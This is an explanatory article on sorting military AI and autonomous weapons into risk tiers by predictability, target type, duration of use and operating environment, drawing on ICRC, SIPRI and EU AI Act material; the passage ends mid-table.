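# Classifying military AI by risk: predictability, target, duration of use and operating environment

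## What does it mean to classify military AI by risk?

Classifying military AI by risk means sorting the AI systems that armed forces use into a few risk tiers and applying the same rules to every system in a tier. The rules range from a ban on the most dangerous systems to tight controls on others and routine checks on the rest. Civilian regulators already work this way. The European Union's AI law, for example, has four tiers. A military version has to account for weapons, enemies who try to make those weapons fail, and a body of law that permits only some killing.

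An anti-radar loitering munition shows why it is hard to assign a weapon to a single risk tier. It is a small uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area until its sensor detects an enemy radar signal, then dives into the source and explodes. Suppose one crew activates it for 20 minutes over empty sea, where the only radar likely to appear belongs to an enemy warship. Another crew activates the same model for six hours over a town, where the radar is mounted on a truck. By the fifth hour, the truck may have parked beside a block of flats or a school. The second use endangers far more people, even though the weapon is the same.

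### Weapons, advice and the law of attack

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines an autonomous weapon system (AWS) as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. UN texts usually use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS). Selecting targets and applying force are the critical functions, and autonomy in other functions, such as navigation, does not make a weapon an AWS. The weapon strikes when sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, sound, radio signals) match a target profile, which is a generalised description of the thing to hit. For the loitering munition, the profile is a set of radar emissions. The crew knows the profile but not which particular object will match it, or when, or where.

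An autonomous weapon does not need AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, alongside certain loitering munitions and the close-in guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Much military AI is also not a weapon. A decision support system is software that informs or recommends military decisions, for example by ranking possible targets, but does not itself release a weapon. In practice, such a system can be hard to distinguish from an autonomous weapon. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, discuss systems that propose a target and wait for a person to approve the strike. They argue that if the person merely approves the machine's calculation without scrutiny, the system is in effect an autonomous weapon "masquerading" as a remote-controlled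 one.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, governs attacks with any of these weapons. The rule of distinction requires the parties to distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if attackers should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and keep civilian harm low. They must also call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the expected harm excessive.

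These duties fall on people, and an AWS makes them harder to carry out because its user has to judge a strike before knowing what the weapon will hit. Lawyers disagree about when such an attack begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues date it from activation, since anything in the area that fits the profile is in danger from then on. The ICRC agrees, and adds that only a human can make the legal assessment, which leaves activation as the last chance to make it. If the attack begins at activation, the crew over the town must be sure at that point that every strike the munition could make, anywhere in its area and at any time in the next six hours, would be lawful. The crew over the sea must make the same judgment, but only for 20 minutes and an area of open water.

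### What a tier adds to a risk

Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. Moving the munition from the sea to the town raises both, because six hours leave more time for the situation to change and more people are near whatever explodes. Harm can come from an unintended engagement, which is a strike on a person or object that the user did not mean to attack, such as a civilian transmitter whose signal resembles the radar's. It can also come from a strike on the intended radar while a crowd is passing it. A better sensor reduces the risk of hitting the transmitter but not the risk to the crowd.

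A risk classification also depends on whose harm it counts. In *A Risk Framework for AI-Enabled Military Systems* (2024), Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, writes that American commanders weigh two risks before deploying a weapon. "Risk to mission" is the effect of using or forgoing the weapon on the mission's success, and "risk to force" is the danger to their own and allied personnel. Danger to civilians is separate, and it can move in the opposite direction. A munition that waits over a town for six hours may spare the pilots who would otherwise have to attack the radar, while endangering the residents. A scheme that combines these risks could place the same weapon in a high tier or a low one, depending on whose safety the assessor had in mind.

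A tier attaches a rule to an estimate of risk, which does not by itself determine how a system should be handled. The rule may be a ban, or it may require approval by a senior official, extra testing, live supervision, or only the ordinary checks. Designers then know before they build a system which requirements it must meet, and a commander in a hurry has less room to argue for an exception. The drawback is that tiers are coarse, so two systems just either side of a boundary get different rules although their risks are nearly equal.

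### The system as built and the particular use

Lawyers already judge a weapon separately from the attacks that use it. The ICRC explains that customary law prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, meaning those that cannot be directed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as IHL requires. To comply, a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A different rule prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and it can apply even when the weapon itself is lawful. The ICRC gives the example of activating an AWS against troop carriers in an area where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

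In the ICRC's view, an AWS with online learning, whose software keeps changing after activation, would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because its user cannot foresee what it will strike. Such a weapon would be unacceptable over both the sea and the town. The anti-radar munition, by contrast, targets military radars, which are military objectives by nature and which a narrow target profile can describe fairly well. Its design may pass legal review, but using it over the town for six hours may still be unlawful.

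Proposals for military tiers draw on four factors: how predictable a system is, what it may strike, how long it runs without a new human decision, and where it operates. Each has a part that the designer fixes and a part that depends on the mission. For the loitering munition the division might look like this:

| Factor | Fixed in the design | Settled by the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | Whether the software stays as tested or goes on learning | Weather, jamming and decoys |
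| Target | The radar signals that can trigger a strike | Which of those signals the crew enables |
| Duration of use | Enough fuel for six hours | A shut-off after 20 minutes |
| Operating environment | The conditions in which the sensor works | Open sea or a town |

A scheme that classifies only the system as built has to ignore the right-hand column or guess at it. If assessors assume the worst plausible use, they needlessly forbid or burden the 20-minute use at sea, but if they assume the best, they permit the six-hour use over the town. Classifying only particular uses means that every mission needs a new assessment, often under time pressure, and that no design is ruled out in advance. Outsiders would also struggle to check compliance, because a foreign inspector can examine a munition but not the shut-off time that a crew will enter next year.

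A reasonable compromise is to give a design a conditional tier, which holds only within stated limits of target, time and place. Any use outside those limits moves to a stricter tier. The legal reviews that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons already allow for this, since they must determine whether the law would prohibit a weapon's use in "some or all circumstances". Even so, Boulanin and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the early stages of a weapon's life. They consider its use in a specific attack most important, and hold that nothing done earlier can replace the user's judgement at that point. Diplomats, by contrast, have tended to treat control as equally important in all the phases that a UN expert group set out in 2018, which run from the first study to the assessment after use.

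### Where the four factors come from

The SIPRI and ICRC report is the clearest source for the four factors, although its purpose was to work out how much control people need over autonomous weapons, and it proposes no tiers. In June 2019 the two organisations brought experts to Stockholm and took them through fictional but realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. The scenarios varied the presence of civilians, the target profile, the sensors and communication links, the weapon's effects, its loitering time and its reliance on machine learning. From this work and from further research, Boulanin and colleagues arrived at three kinds of control:

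- Controls on the parameters of use limit the type of target, the time and area of operation and the weapon's effects. They include fail-safes, such as self-destruction if the weapon leaves its area.
- Controls on the environment confine the weapon to places without civilians, or keep civilians out with exclusion zones, barriers and warnings.
- Controls through human–machine interaction let a person supervise the weapon and veto a strike or switch the weapon off.

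Because the absence of a control raises risk, the list of controls can also serve as a list of risk factors. Target and duration fall under the parameters of use, and the operating environment is a separate category. Boulanin and colleagues treat predictability, by contrast, as what all the controls are meant to protect. The user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects, and the controls reduce or compensate for the uncertainty that autonomy brings. Even simple software that follows fixed rules is hard to predict in this sense, because the result of a strike depends on what surrounds the target at the time.

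The four factors overlap. A system's effects become less predictable when it runs for longer or in a busier place, even if its code stays the same. A scheme that scores duration, environment and predictability separately and then adds the scores can therefore count the same danger twice.

Human supervision is missing from the four as a factor of its own. It enters partly through duration, which counts the time until the next human decision. There are good reasons not to rely on it for more. An enemy can jam the communication link. The delay between a supervisor's decision and the weapon's response can run from milliseconds to minutes, and attention fades over a long watch. Supervision also takes a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of humans needed to run robots safely:

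N_h = N_v + N_p + 1

The number of people needed (N_h) is the number of vehicles (N_v) plus the number of payloads they carry (N_p), plus one safety officer. One vehicle with one payload needs three people, and ten such vehicles need 21.

The controls can partly substitute for one another. A weapon that runs for a long time needs a narrower target profile, a smaller operating area and better fail-safes than one that runs briefly. The Stockholm exercise suggested that no single combination suits every situation, and Boulanin and colleagues recommend choosing the mix case by case, based on the weapon, the environment and the user. This advice fits conditional tiers much better than fixed tiers for whole models of weapon.

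Some of the Stockholm participants saw the legal difficulties of autonomous weapons as engineering problems, and thought a weapon would need less human control during an attack as the technology improved. On that view, a system could later move to a lower risk tier. Others held that IHL requires human value judgements however capable the machine becomes, so better sensors alone could never justify the move. Both groups accepted the three kinds of control as a minimum, and the ICRC has since based its proposals for bans and limits on much the same factors.

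### The EU's civilian model

The best-known AI risk tiers are those in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Council of the EU's explanatory page, *Artificial intelligence act*, lists four levels. The Act bans uses that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in the workplace. High-risk systems, such as software for diagnosing disease, driving cars and managing workers, can enter the market only if they meet strict requirements, including rigorous testing and human supervision. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, must meet transparency requirements, such as telling users that AI generated what they are reading. The Act does not regulate minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters and AI-powered games.

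In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* (2025), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation, which treats AI systems as products that common European rules must make safe, with stricter requirements for higher risks. The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, this covers the function the system performs and the specific purpose and manner of its use. The Act's approach therefore falls somewhere between classifying a system as built and classifying a single use. It would not distinguish between using the loitering munition over the sea and using it over the town, because the intended purpose in both cases is to destroy enemy radars.

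The EU's AI Act does not cover military systems. Article 2(3), quoted in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, exempts AI marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". According to *Recital 24*, this is because public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The exemption depends on how a system is used. An image-recognition program built for an army comes under the Act if a police force adopts it, but an army can use a civilian program without coming under the Act.

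The deeper obstacle to borrowing the Act's levels is that they measure a different kind of harm from the one IHL tries to prevent. The European Commission says the banned practices are prohibited because they violate fundamental rights, and the high-risk level covers threats to people's safety or rights. A peacetime product that kills people has failed, but IHL allows armed forces to kill enemy combatants and accepts some civilian deaths provided they are not excessive. If a military scheme measured severity by loss of life alone, a strike that sank a warship with its crew could rank above one that killed a family beside a radar truck. The scheme has to measure attacks on protected people and objects, and excessive incidental harm. Human rights law still matters to soldiers, for instance when they do police work during a conflict, but it is not the main test for an attack on an enemy radar.

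Some of the Act's criteria would also suit military systems. Under Article 7, in the text that Smuha introduces, the Commission must consider how autonomously a system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily its outcome can be reversed before adding a use to the high-risk list. Shanahan calls the EU approach a useful starting point for a military hierarchy and proposes one with five levels. But he argues that the foundations of the EU approach "diverge fundamentally" from military needs, because a military system has to work in combat as well as be capable of lawful use. Testing is also a weaker guide to how a system will perform in combat. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and other countermeasures among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime conditions. For example, an anti-radar munition that has passed every trial may still be drawn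 to a decoy transmitter on the roof of a block of flats.

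## How can predictability be measured, and where can a line be drawn?

A weapon may be called predictable if it performs consistently in tests, if its effects in a particular use are foreseeable, or if people understand how it works and can explain what it does. A weapon can meet one of these standards and fail another, so a rule that permits only "predictable" weapons means little until its drafters specify which standard they mean.

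The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting of technical experts, uses the anti-personnel landmine to illustrate the difference. A mine that always detonates under a certain weight is highly reliable, in the ICRC's sense of performing consistently, and its mechanism is easy to understand. But the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it, or when, and the resulting harm to civilians led states to ban such mines in 1997. The anti-radar loitering munition is unpredictable in the same way, even if its radar-seeking mechanism is reliable and simple.

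A weapon's effects can also be predictable when its decisions can't be explained. Suppose a neural network, which is software that learns from examples instead of following written rules, controls a warship's close-in gun, and nobody can explain why it classified a particular object as a missile. The crew can still foresee the gun's effects fairly well if it can fire only at fast objects approaching the ship, and only over a few kilometres of empty sea.

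Foreseeable effects matter most in the law of attack because distinction and proportionality concern what a strike does. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) measure predictability by how well people can foresee a system's behaviour when they deploy it, including correct outcomes as well as errors. For example, a munition that hits an enemy radar beside a full school can work exactly as designed and still have a result that its crew may not have foreseen.

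*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. A recognition system that is right 90% of the time and fails only in fog may be safer than one that is right 97% of the time but fails without a visible pattern, because a commander can wait for the fog to clear.

### Where unpredictability comes from

Online learning is the most obvious source of unpredictability, because the weapon can change after testing. According to the ICRC, most civilian developers stop training a system before they release it, since continued learning leads to more errors. But online learning also appeals to militaries, because a weapon with fixed software can fall behind an enemy who adapts. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute, notes that spam filters keep up with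 spammers by adapting continually.

Even software that never changes can be used in conditions that its training data did not cover. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several ways in which conditions can shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different, for example because the light is poorer. In a concept shift, the inputs look the same but their correct label changes. For example, the kind of truck that carried rockets last month may carry refugees this month. In a label shift, the mix of objects changes, but each kind of object looks the same as before.

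Label shift is easy to overlook. Suppose a recognition system correctly flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 1% of civilian ones. In a trial where half the trucks are military, about 99% of the trucks it flags are military. Above a road where only 100 of 10,000 trucks are military, the same system flags 95 military trucks and 99 civilian ones, so most of the trucks it flags are civilian.

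Opaque models make such failures harder to anticipate. A deep neural network gives an answer without reasons, so testers cannot inspect its code to find where it will fail. It can also make mistakes that no person would. Kwik describes an experiment in which image classifiers identified a tabby cat as an elephant after researchers laid a grey texture over the picture. Some tools generate explanations for a network's outputs, but those explanations can be wrong.

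Swarms are harder to predict because the machines in them can affect each other. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and 100 drones form 4,950. Even if each drone follows simple rules, the group may behave in ways that nobody programmed. In a 2025 position paper, the ICRC holds that users could know a complex swarm's behaviour only as a set of probabilities, and doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects.

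Enemies also try to cause failures. The ICRC's 2019 report cites research in which a few small stickers made an image-recognition system read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Developers can train a system to resist known tricks, but an attacker needs to find only one weakness that they missed. The user may not know about that weakness until the enemy exploits it.

### Performance in unfamiliar conditions

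Several experiments published in 2026 measured how much accuracy recognition software loses when its surroundings change. None tested a fielded weapon, but they used the kinds of sensors and software that target recognition depends on.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) can produce images of the ground at night and in any weather. Researchers have long tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and modern networks identify the right vehicle in about 99% of the images. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the vehicle in every image, leaving only a thin frame of ground, and trained a network on what remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing, because it had learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle.

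Shaya then used a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, which contains 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The network was trained on images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 96.8% on images held back from those scenes, but 22.8% on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. A network given images with the background removed scored 30.8% in the new scenes, so the background explained only a small part of the drop. Specialised training on radar images did not solve the problem either. A model that had already learned from about 180,000 of them scored 16.8%.

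Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from the angles used in training. It averaged 57% when the test angle differed from the nearest training angle by 15 degrees, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya also gave a network images of most vehicles at the test angle but left out those of a few vehicles. With a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing vehicles was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network had no images of any vehicle at that angle. The network assigned most images of the missing vehicles to types it had seen from that angle. In a weapon, this effect could lead to unintended engagements if the software mistook a poorly documented civilian truck for a well-documented military one.

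Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, found a smaller drop in a study of software that detects landmines in ordinary colour images. They compared 35 versions of the software on replica mines, in familiar surroundings in Italy and unfamiliar ones in the United States. Scores range from 0 to 1 and are higher when the software finds more mines with fewer false alarms. The best score was 0.908 in familiar surroundings and 0.799 in unfamiliar ones, but these came from different models, so the familiar test did not identify the best model for new terrain. Lekhak and colleagues also found that the original dataset had swapped the labels of two mine types in the unfamiliar images. Correcting this raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points, so the labelling error accounted for part of the apparent failure to generalise.

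Some systems degrade only modestly on unfamiliar data. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) tested a civilian vehicle classifier on 311 images from an unfamiliar dataset recorded from a bicycle. Three of the four main vehicle classes stayed at 0.90 or above on F1, a score that combines missed vehicles and false identifications. The fourth, minivans, fell from 0.91 to 0.72, mostly because the software declined to classify 25% of them, up from 2.4%. In a weapon, declining to classify an object could mean holding fire, which is much safer than confidently misidentifying it.

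The size of the loss in one system is therefore a poor guide to the loss in another. Shaya's scene test was severe because the network was trained on two simple scenes and tested on three cluttered ones, and an army with more varied data would probably do better. But varied data may not be enough. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* about a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but check and adjust it only in temperate Europe. The adjustments can make it worse in the tropics, and nobody will notice until it is used there.

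A drop in a system's accuracy is hard to notice in war because there are usually no confirmed correct answers to check its outputs against. Engineers can estimate accuracy from the outputs alone, but *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that one common family of such methods tends to overestimate performance once conditions have shifted. It proposes a better method, which compares the outputs with the mix of labels in the training data. A commander who relies on a weapon's own reported confidence may therefore overestimate its accuracy most where it performs worst.

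### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the anti-radar munition goes through n independent trials and never attacks the wrong kind of object. This does not show that its error rate is zero. If the true probability of an error in each trial is p, the probability of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

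(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without an error, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. They need 3,000 error-free trials to lower that bound to 0.1%, and 30,000 to lower it to 0.01%. A single error in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6%. Even a 1% error rate is significant for a weapon that an army uses often, because the chance of at least one error in 100 strikes is 63%.

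The calculation also rests on assumptions that war tends to break:

- The trials must be independent. Three hundred images from one pass over the same truck are nearly copies of each other and count for far fewer than 300 trials. Shaya avoided splitting the radar images at random for this reason, since near-duplicates would have ended up in both the training set and the test set.
- The conditions of use must match those of the trials. In Shaya's experiment the error rate rose from 3.2% in familiar scenes to 77.2% in new ones, about 24 times as high. Testing five terrains in four kinds of weather from three angles means 60 combinations, and 300 trials of each come to 18,000.
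- The weapon must stay the same. If it learns in use, the trials describe a version that no longer exists.
- The cases must arise roughly by chance. An enemy picks them on purpose, and a decoy that never featured in the trials might work every time.

Even when these assumptions hold, the 3/n bound covers only attacks on the wrong kind of object, not the danger to civilians near a target of the right kind.

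Simulation makes it easier to run more trials, but the ICRC points out that an accurate simulation requires its builders to know all the critical scenarios in advance. Testers also cannot say what share of a system's possible responses they have covered. The confidence scores that software often produces, such as "94% pedestrian", are not measured failure rates. Testing can support a limited statement, such as "the failure rate is below 1% against these three radars, over open sea, with this version of the software", which suits a conditional tier.

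### Choosing between a technical test and an effects test

Predictability is a matter of degree, but a ban must specify which weapons it covers. In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues describe a spectrum from entirely predictable to completely unpredictable and expect no real weapon to sit at either end. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) asks what level of predictability is appropriate for a given use and how to ensure that a weapon reaches it.

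One way to draw the line is a technical test, which asks whether the weapon learns in use. IEET's *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, takes this approach when it calls it "foolhardy" to deploy systems that can alter their own programming. The alternative is an effects test, which asks whether people can foresee and limit what the weapon does. The ICRC's proposed ban is of this type. It covers autonomous weapons designed in such a way that their effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The two tests give different answers for many weapons:

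| Weapon | Does it learn in use? | Can users foresee and limit its effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | No | No |
| Frozen image-recognition weapon in untested terrain | No | No |
| Swarm that follows fixed rules | No | Doubtful |
| Ship's gun that keeps correcting its aim for barrel wear, over empty sea | Yes | Yes |

An inspector with access to the software can apply the technical test before anyone uses the weapon. But the test would ban the ship's gun, whose learning is harmless, and permit the other three weapons. Kwik considers the worry about changing software "often overstated", since adjusting individual settings in a network does not fundamentally alter how it behaves. The test is also easy to evade, because an army could retrain a weapon every night and freeze it every morning so that it never learns during an attack.

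Stricter definitions of learning miss even more. Simmons-Edler and colleagues criticise an influential definition that covers only systems which expand their capabilities beyond human expectations without human help, because it leaves out most weapons in service or close to it. They would apply extra oversight to any military system that needs machine learning to function, carries the associated risks, and contributes to decisions on lethal force. This would cover the frozen image-recognition weapon but not older weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli radar-seeking munition from the 1980s, which Simmons-Edler and colleagues regard as predictable because its tracking is simple. The ICRC calls weapons of this type highly unpredictable. The two assessments are compatible, because Simmons-Edler and colleagues are judging the mechanism and the ICRC is judging the consequences, but a regulator who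 wants to protect the people near the radar needs the ICRC's sense of predictability.

The effects test fits the law better, but it depends on the word "sufficiently", which has no numerical threshold. A strict reading would ban every autonomous weapon, since the ICRC itself says that all of them will always be unpredictable to some degree. Requiring people to be able to explain the effects could also rule out a ship's gun with an opaque network, even over empty sea. Blanchard and colleagues object that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if its actual impact is negligible. Under a loose reading, a government can approve almost anything by declaring that its commanders understand the weapon. The test can also miss an undiscovered dangerous flaw, because reviewers acting in good faith will believe that the effects are foreseeable. Lawyers have not settled how much explanation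 the law requires. The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) still poses the question of whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome.

A single maximum error rate for all weapons would not work, because the same rate is more dangerous in some places than others. An error rate of 1% might be tolerable for a gun that shoots at missiles over open water but not for a munition over a town. Taddeo and colleagues argue that the acceptable risk should fall as the impact of a system's decisions rises. They suggest adapting a principle from British safety regulation under which operators must reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable".

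The two tests work better together. Technical features such as online learning or swarming can serve as warning signs. A state that wanted to field a weapon with such features would have to show, with test results for stated conditions, that its users can foresee and limit the effects, or the ban would apply. Weapons without these features would still have to pass the effects test, because otherwise the ban would not cover mines. Borderline cases would still require judgement, but a government's own assurance would no longer be enough.

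### The objection that all weapons are unpredictable

Critics of a predictability threshold can point out that weapons have always missed or malfunctioned at times, and that the law tolerates honest mistakes. Kwik observes that a state would not normally reconsider the legality of a rocket because freezing weather or turbulence caused one unprecedented malfunction. On this view, AI needs no special rule because the ordinary law on indiscriminate weapons is enough.

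In UNIDIR's announcement of a later report, Holland Michel says that all complex weapons fail, but that the failures of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". Artillery shells usually scatter around the point the gunner aimed at, and the gunner can estimate by how much. A recognition error, however, can send a weapon to an object that nobody aimed at, anywhere in the area where it operates. A faulty fuse affects only one shell, but a flaw in a recognition model is present in every weapon that runs it, and all of them may make the same mistake on the same day.

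The objection still has some force against rules that single out AI, because even a very simple device, such as an anti-personnel mine, can be intolerably unpredictable. It is weaker against a test based on effects, which applies to both mines and neural networks.

### Reviewing a weapon after deployment

Kwik answers the objection differently, arguing that some failures are impossible to foresee but armed forces can stop them from recurring. In Kwik's hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because a pattern in the region's traditional clothing, seen from one particular angle, causes the software to misidentify the wearers. The testers had checked for local clothing, but not from that angle.

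Only people's knowledge of the weapon had changed, which Kwik calls an "epistemic transformation". Freezing the software would not have helped, because the flaw was there from the start. Nor would rules that require a new legal review only when someone modifies a weapon. Kwik proposes a framework called Iterative Assessment to deal with such changes in knowledge.

The legal part of the framework, Iterative Review, keeps a weapon's legal approval provisional after the armed force adopts it. Reviewers collect data from its use and can restrict it or withdraw approval without delay. They might, for example, forbid using the drones in regions where people commonly wear the distinctive clothing. Such a decision would probably take longer than the month in which the civilians died, so Kwik adds an operational part, Iterative Assessment in Deployment. Commanders monitor what their weapons do to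 civilians, share reports with other units and their superiors, and respond before anyone has found the exact cause. A commander might stop using the drones or fly them only where reconnaissance has found no local civilians. Kwik would not accept merely checking that nobody in the area was wearing the distinctive clothing, because at that stage the link to clothing is still a guess.

Shared reports matter because a rare flaw can escape both testers and individual platoons. Suppose the flaw causes a wrongful strike once in every 500 engagements. Testers running 300 trials would have a 55% chance of missing it. If 20 platoons then used the drones 100 times each, they could expect four wrongful strikes in total. But any one platoon would have an 82% chance of seeing none, and a commander who saw one might take it for an isolated accident. Only someone who read all the reports would be likely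 to notice the pattern.

In principle, each use without an error also adds to n and lowers the 3/n bound, with the advantage that the data come from the conditions where the weapon operates. This works only if somebody checks the results. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan which found that the United States devotes too few resources to collecting data after attacks, and notes that most assessments are about whether the strike achieved its military aim and seldom cover civilians. If an army counts strikes that nobody investigated as error-free, it lowers its estimate of the error rate without lowering the actual rate.

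Kwik acknowledges other limits. The framework is a recommendation, not a legal duty. It takes staff and money that smaller armed forces may lack, and it relies on users acting in good faith. It is also hard to reconcile with the legal reviews that Article 36 requires, because a provisional approval does not settle whether a weapon is lawful. Kwik responds that a reviewer needs only a reasonable belief that the weapon is lawful, based on the information available at the time.

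Civilians bear the greatest harm, because the framework relies on evidence from accidents that have already happened to them. Kwik therefore presents it as an addition to testing and legal review before deployment, not a replacement. For risk tiers, this means that evidence from the field can justify moving a weapon to a stricter tier at once, but a move to a looser tier should wait until someone has checked many uses. A promise to monitor a weapon does not justify fielding it when nobody can foresee its effects.

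## Why does the kind of target change the risk?

A weapon that identifies every object correctly can still strike unlawfully, because the legal status of some targets can change within moments. A warship is a lawful target almost whenever a sensor finds it, but a soldier who is a lawful target now may be wounded and unable to fight a minute later, and IHL would then forbid the attack.

The user of an autonomous weapon system (AWS) has to allow in advance for changes in a target's legal classification. The ICRC holds that users must judge every possible strike when they activate the weapon, and so concludes that they should use these weapons only against targets whose classification will probably stay the same until the strike. Targets can therefore be ranked by how much judgement it takes to identify them lawfully.

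### From missiles to trucks

Deciding to fire on an incoming missile takes the least judgement. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, automatically engages anti-ship missiles at sea and rockets and mortar rounds on land, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL, 2025). A missile has no crew or civilian use and cannot surrender, and its speed and course distinguish it from almost everything else in the sky. The Phalanx can also engage fast aircraft, which may have people on board, so it poses the lowest risk only when its operators restrict it to missiles, rockets and mortar rounds.

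Objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks and warships, need somewhat more assessment. Under Article 52 of Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warship's contribution varies little with circumstances. Such objects are also fairly easy to tell from civilian ones. The ICRC notes that a weapon searching for the sonar signature and shape of an enemy submarine is unlikely to react to a merchant ship.

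Some judgement is still needed even here. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that classing rocket launchers as military by nature does not establish that the object the sensor has detected is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. The second condition, military advantage, may not be met either, since destroying a disarmed tank outside a museum would bring none.

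Objects that become military only through their use, purpose or location are much harder to identify as military. The ICRC's examples include a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Purpose means intended future use, so the attacker has to work out what the enemy plans to do. If there is doubt about an object that normally serves civilian purposes, Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to presume it is civilian.

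If an army requisitions a civilian truck to carry soldiers to the front for two hours a day, then on the ICRC's reasoning the truck is a military objective only during those two hours. A weapon that recognised the truck perfectly but struck at a random time of day would have a 1 in 12 chance of striking lawfully. Better recognition would not improve those odds, because the truck looks the same whether it is carrying soldiers or vegetables. A weapon that targets that type of truck could also hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

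### Why people are the hardest targets

Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Combatants stop being lawful targets when they are *hors de combat* (out of the fight), which means they have surrendered, fallen into enemy hands or become unable to defend themselves because of wounds, sickness or unconsciousness. A person can gain or lose protection from attack within seconds, often without a change in the features that a target profile describes, such as body heat, shape or clothing.

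The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who plans to sell them for personal gain remains protected, but one who is helping the enemy is taking a direct part in hostilities. A sensor might record the same movements in both cases.

Surrender is also hard to recognise. A soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Even states disagree about what a white flag means. The United States and Canada take it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender. Wounded soldiers may lie still or gesture incoherently, and those who move towards the enemy to get help can look like attackers.

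In its October 2025 position paper, later updated, the ICRC argues that no generalised profile is likely to cover all these signals. It finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using an AWS against people would not carry a significant risk of violating IHL, but it stops short of calling every such attack unlawful.

Using these weapons in large numbers creates another danger. IHL prohibits denial of quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC warns that using a swarm that cannot recognise surrender or injury could violate this rule, because its users could expect it to keep striking people who were already out of the fight.

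The ICRC recommends that a treaty ban AWS designed or used to target people directly and restrict all others to military objectives by nature. This would allow attacks on missiles and warships, subject to further limits, but not on people or requisitioned trucks.

### How broadly the user describes the target

The risk also depends on how much the user's description leaves open. Ravi Panwar, in *A Qualitative Risk Evaluation Model for AI-Enabled Military Systems*, distinguishes an explicit description, which picks out particular targets, from a parameterised one, which gives a type of target and limits of place and time. Beyond these lie open-ended descriptions. Each step leaves more for the machine to settle:

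| Description | Example | Settled by the user | Left to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | One ship, known by its unique visual profile | Which ship to attack and whether it is a lawful target | Whether the object in view is that ship |
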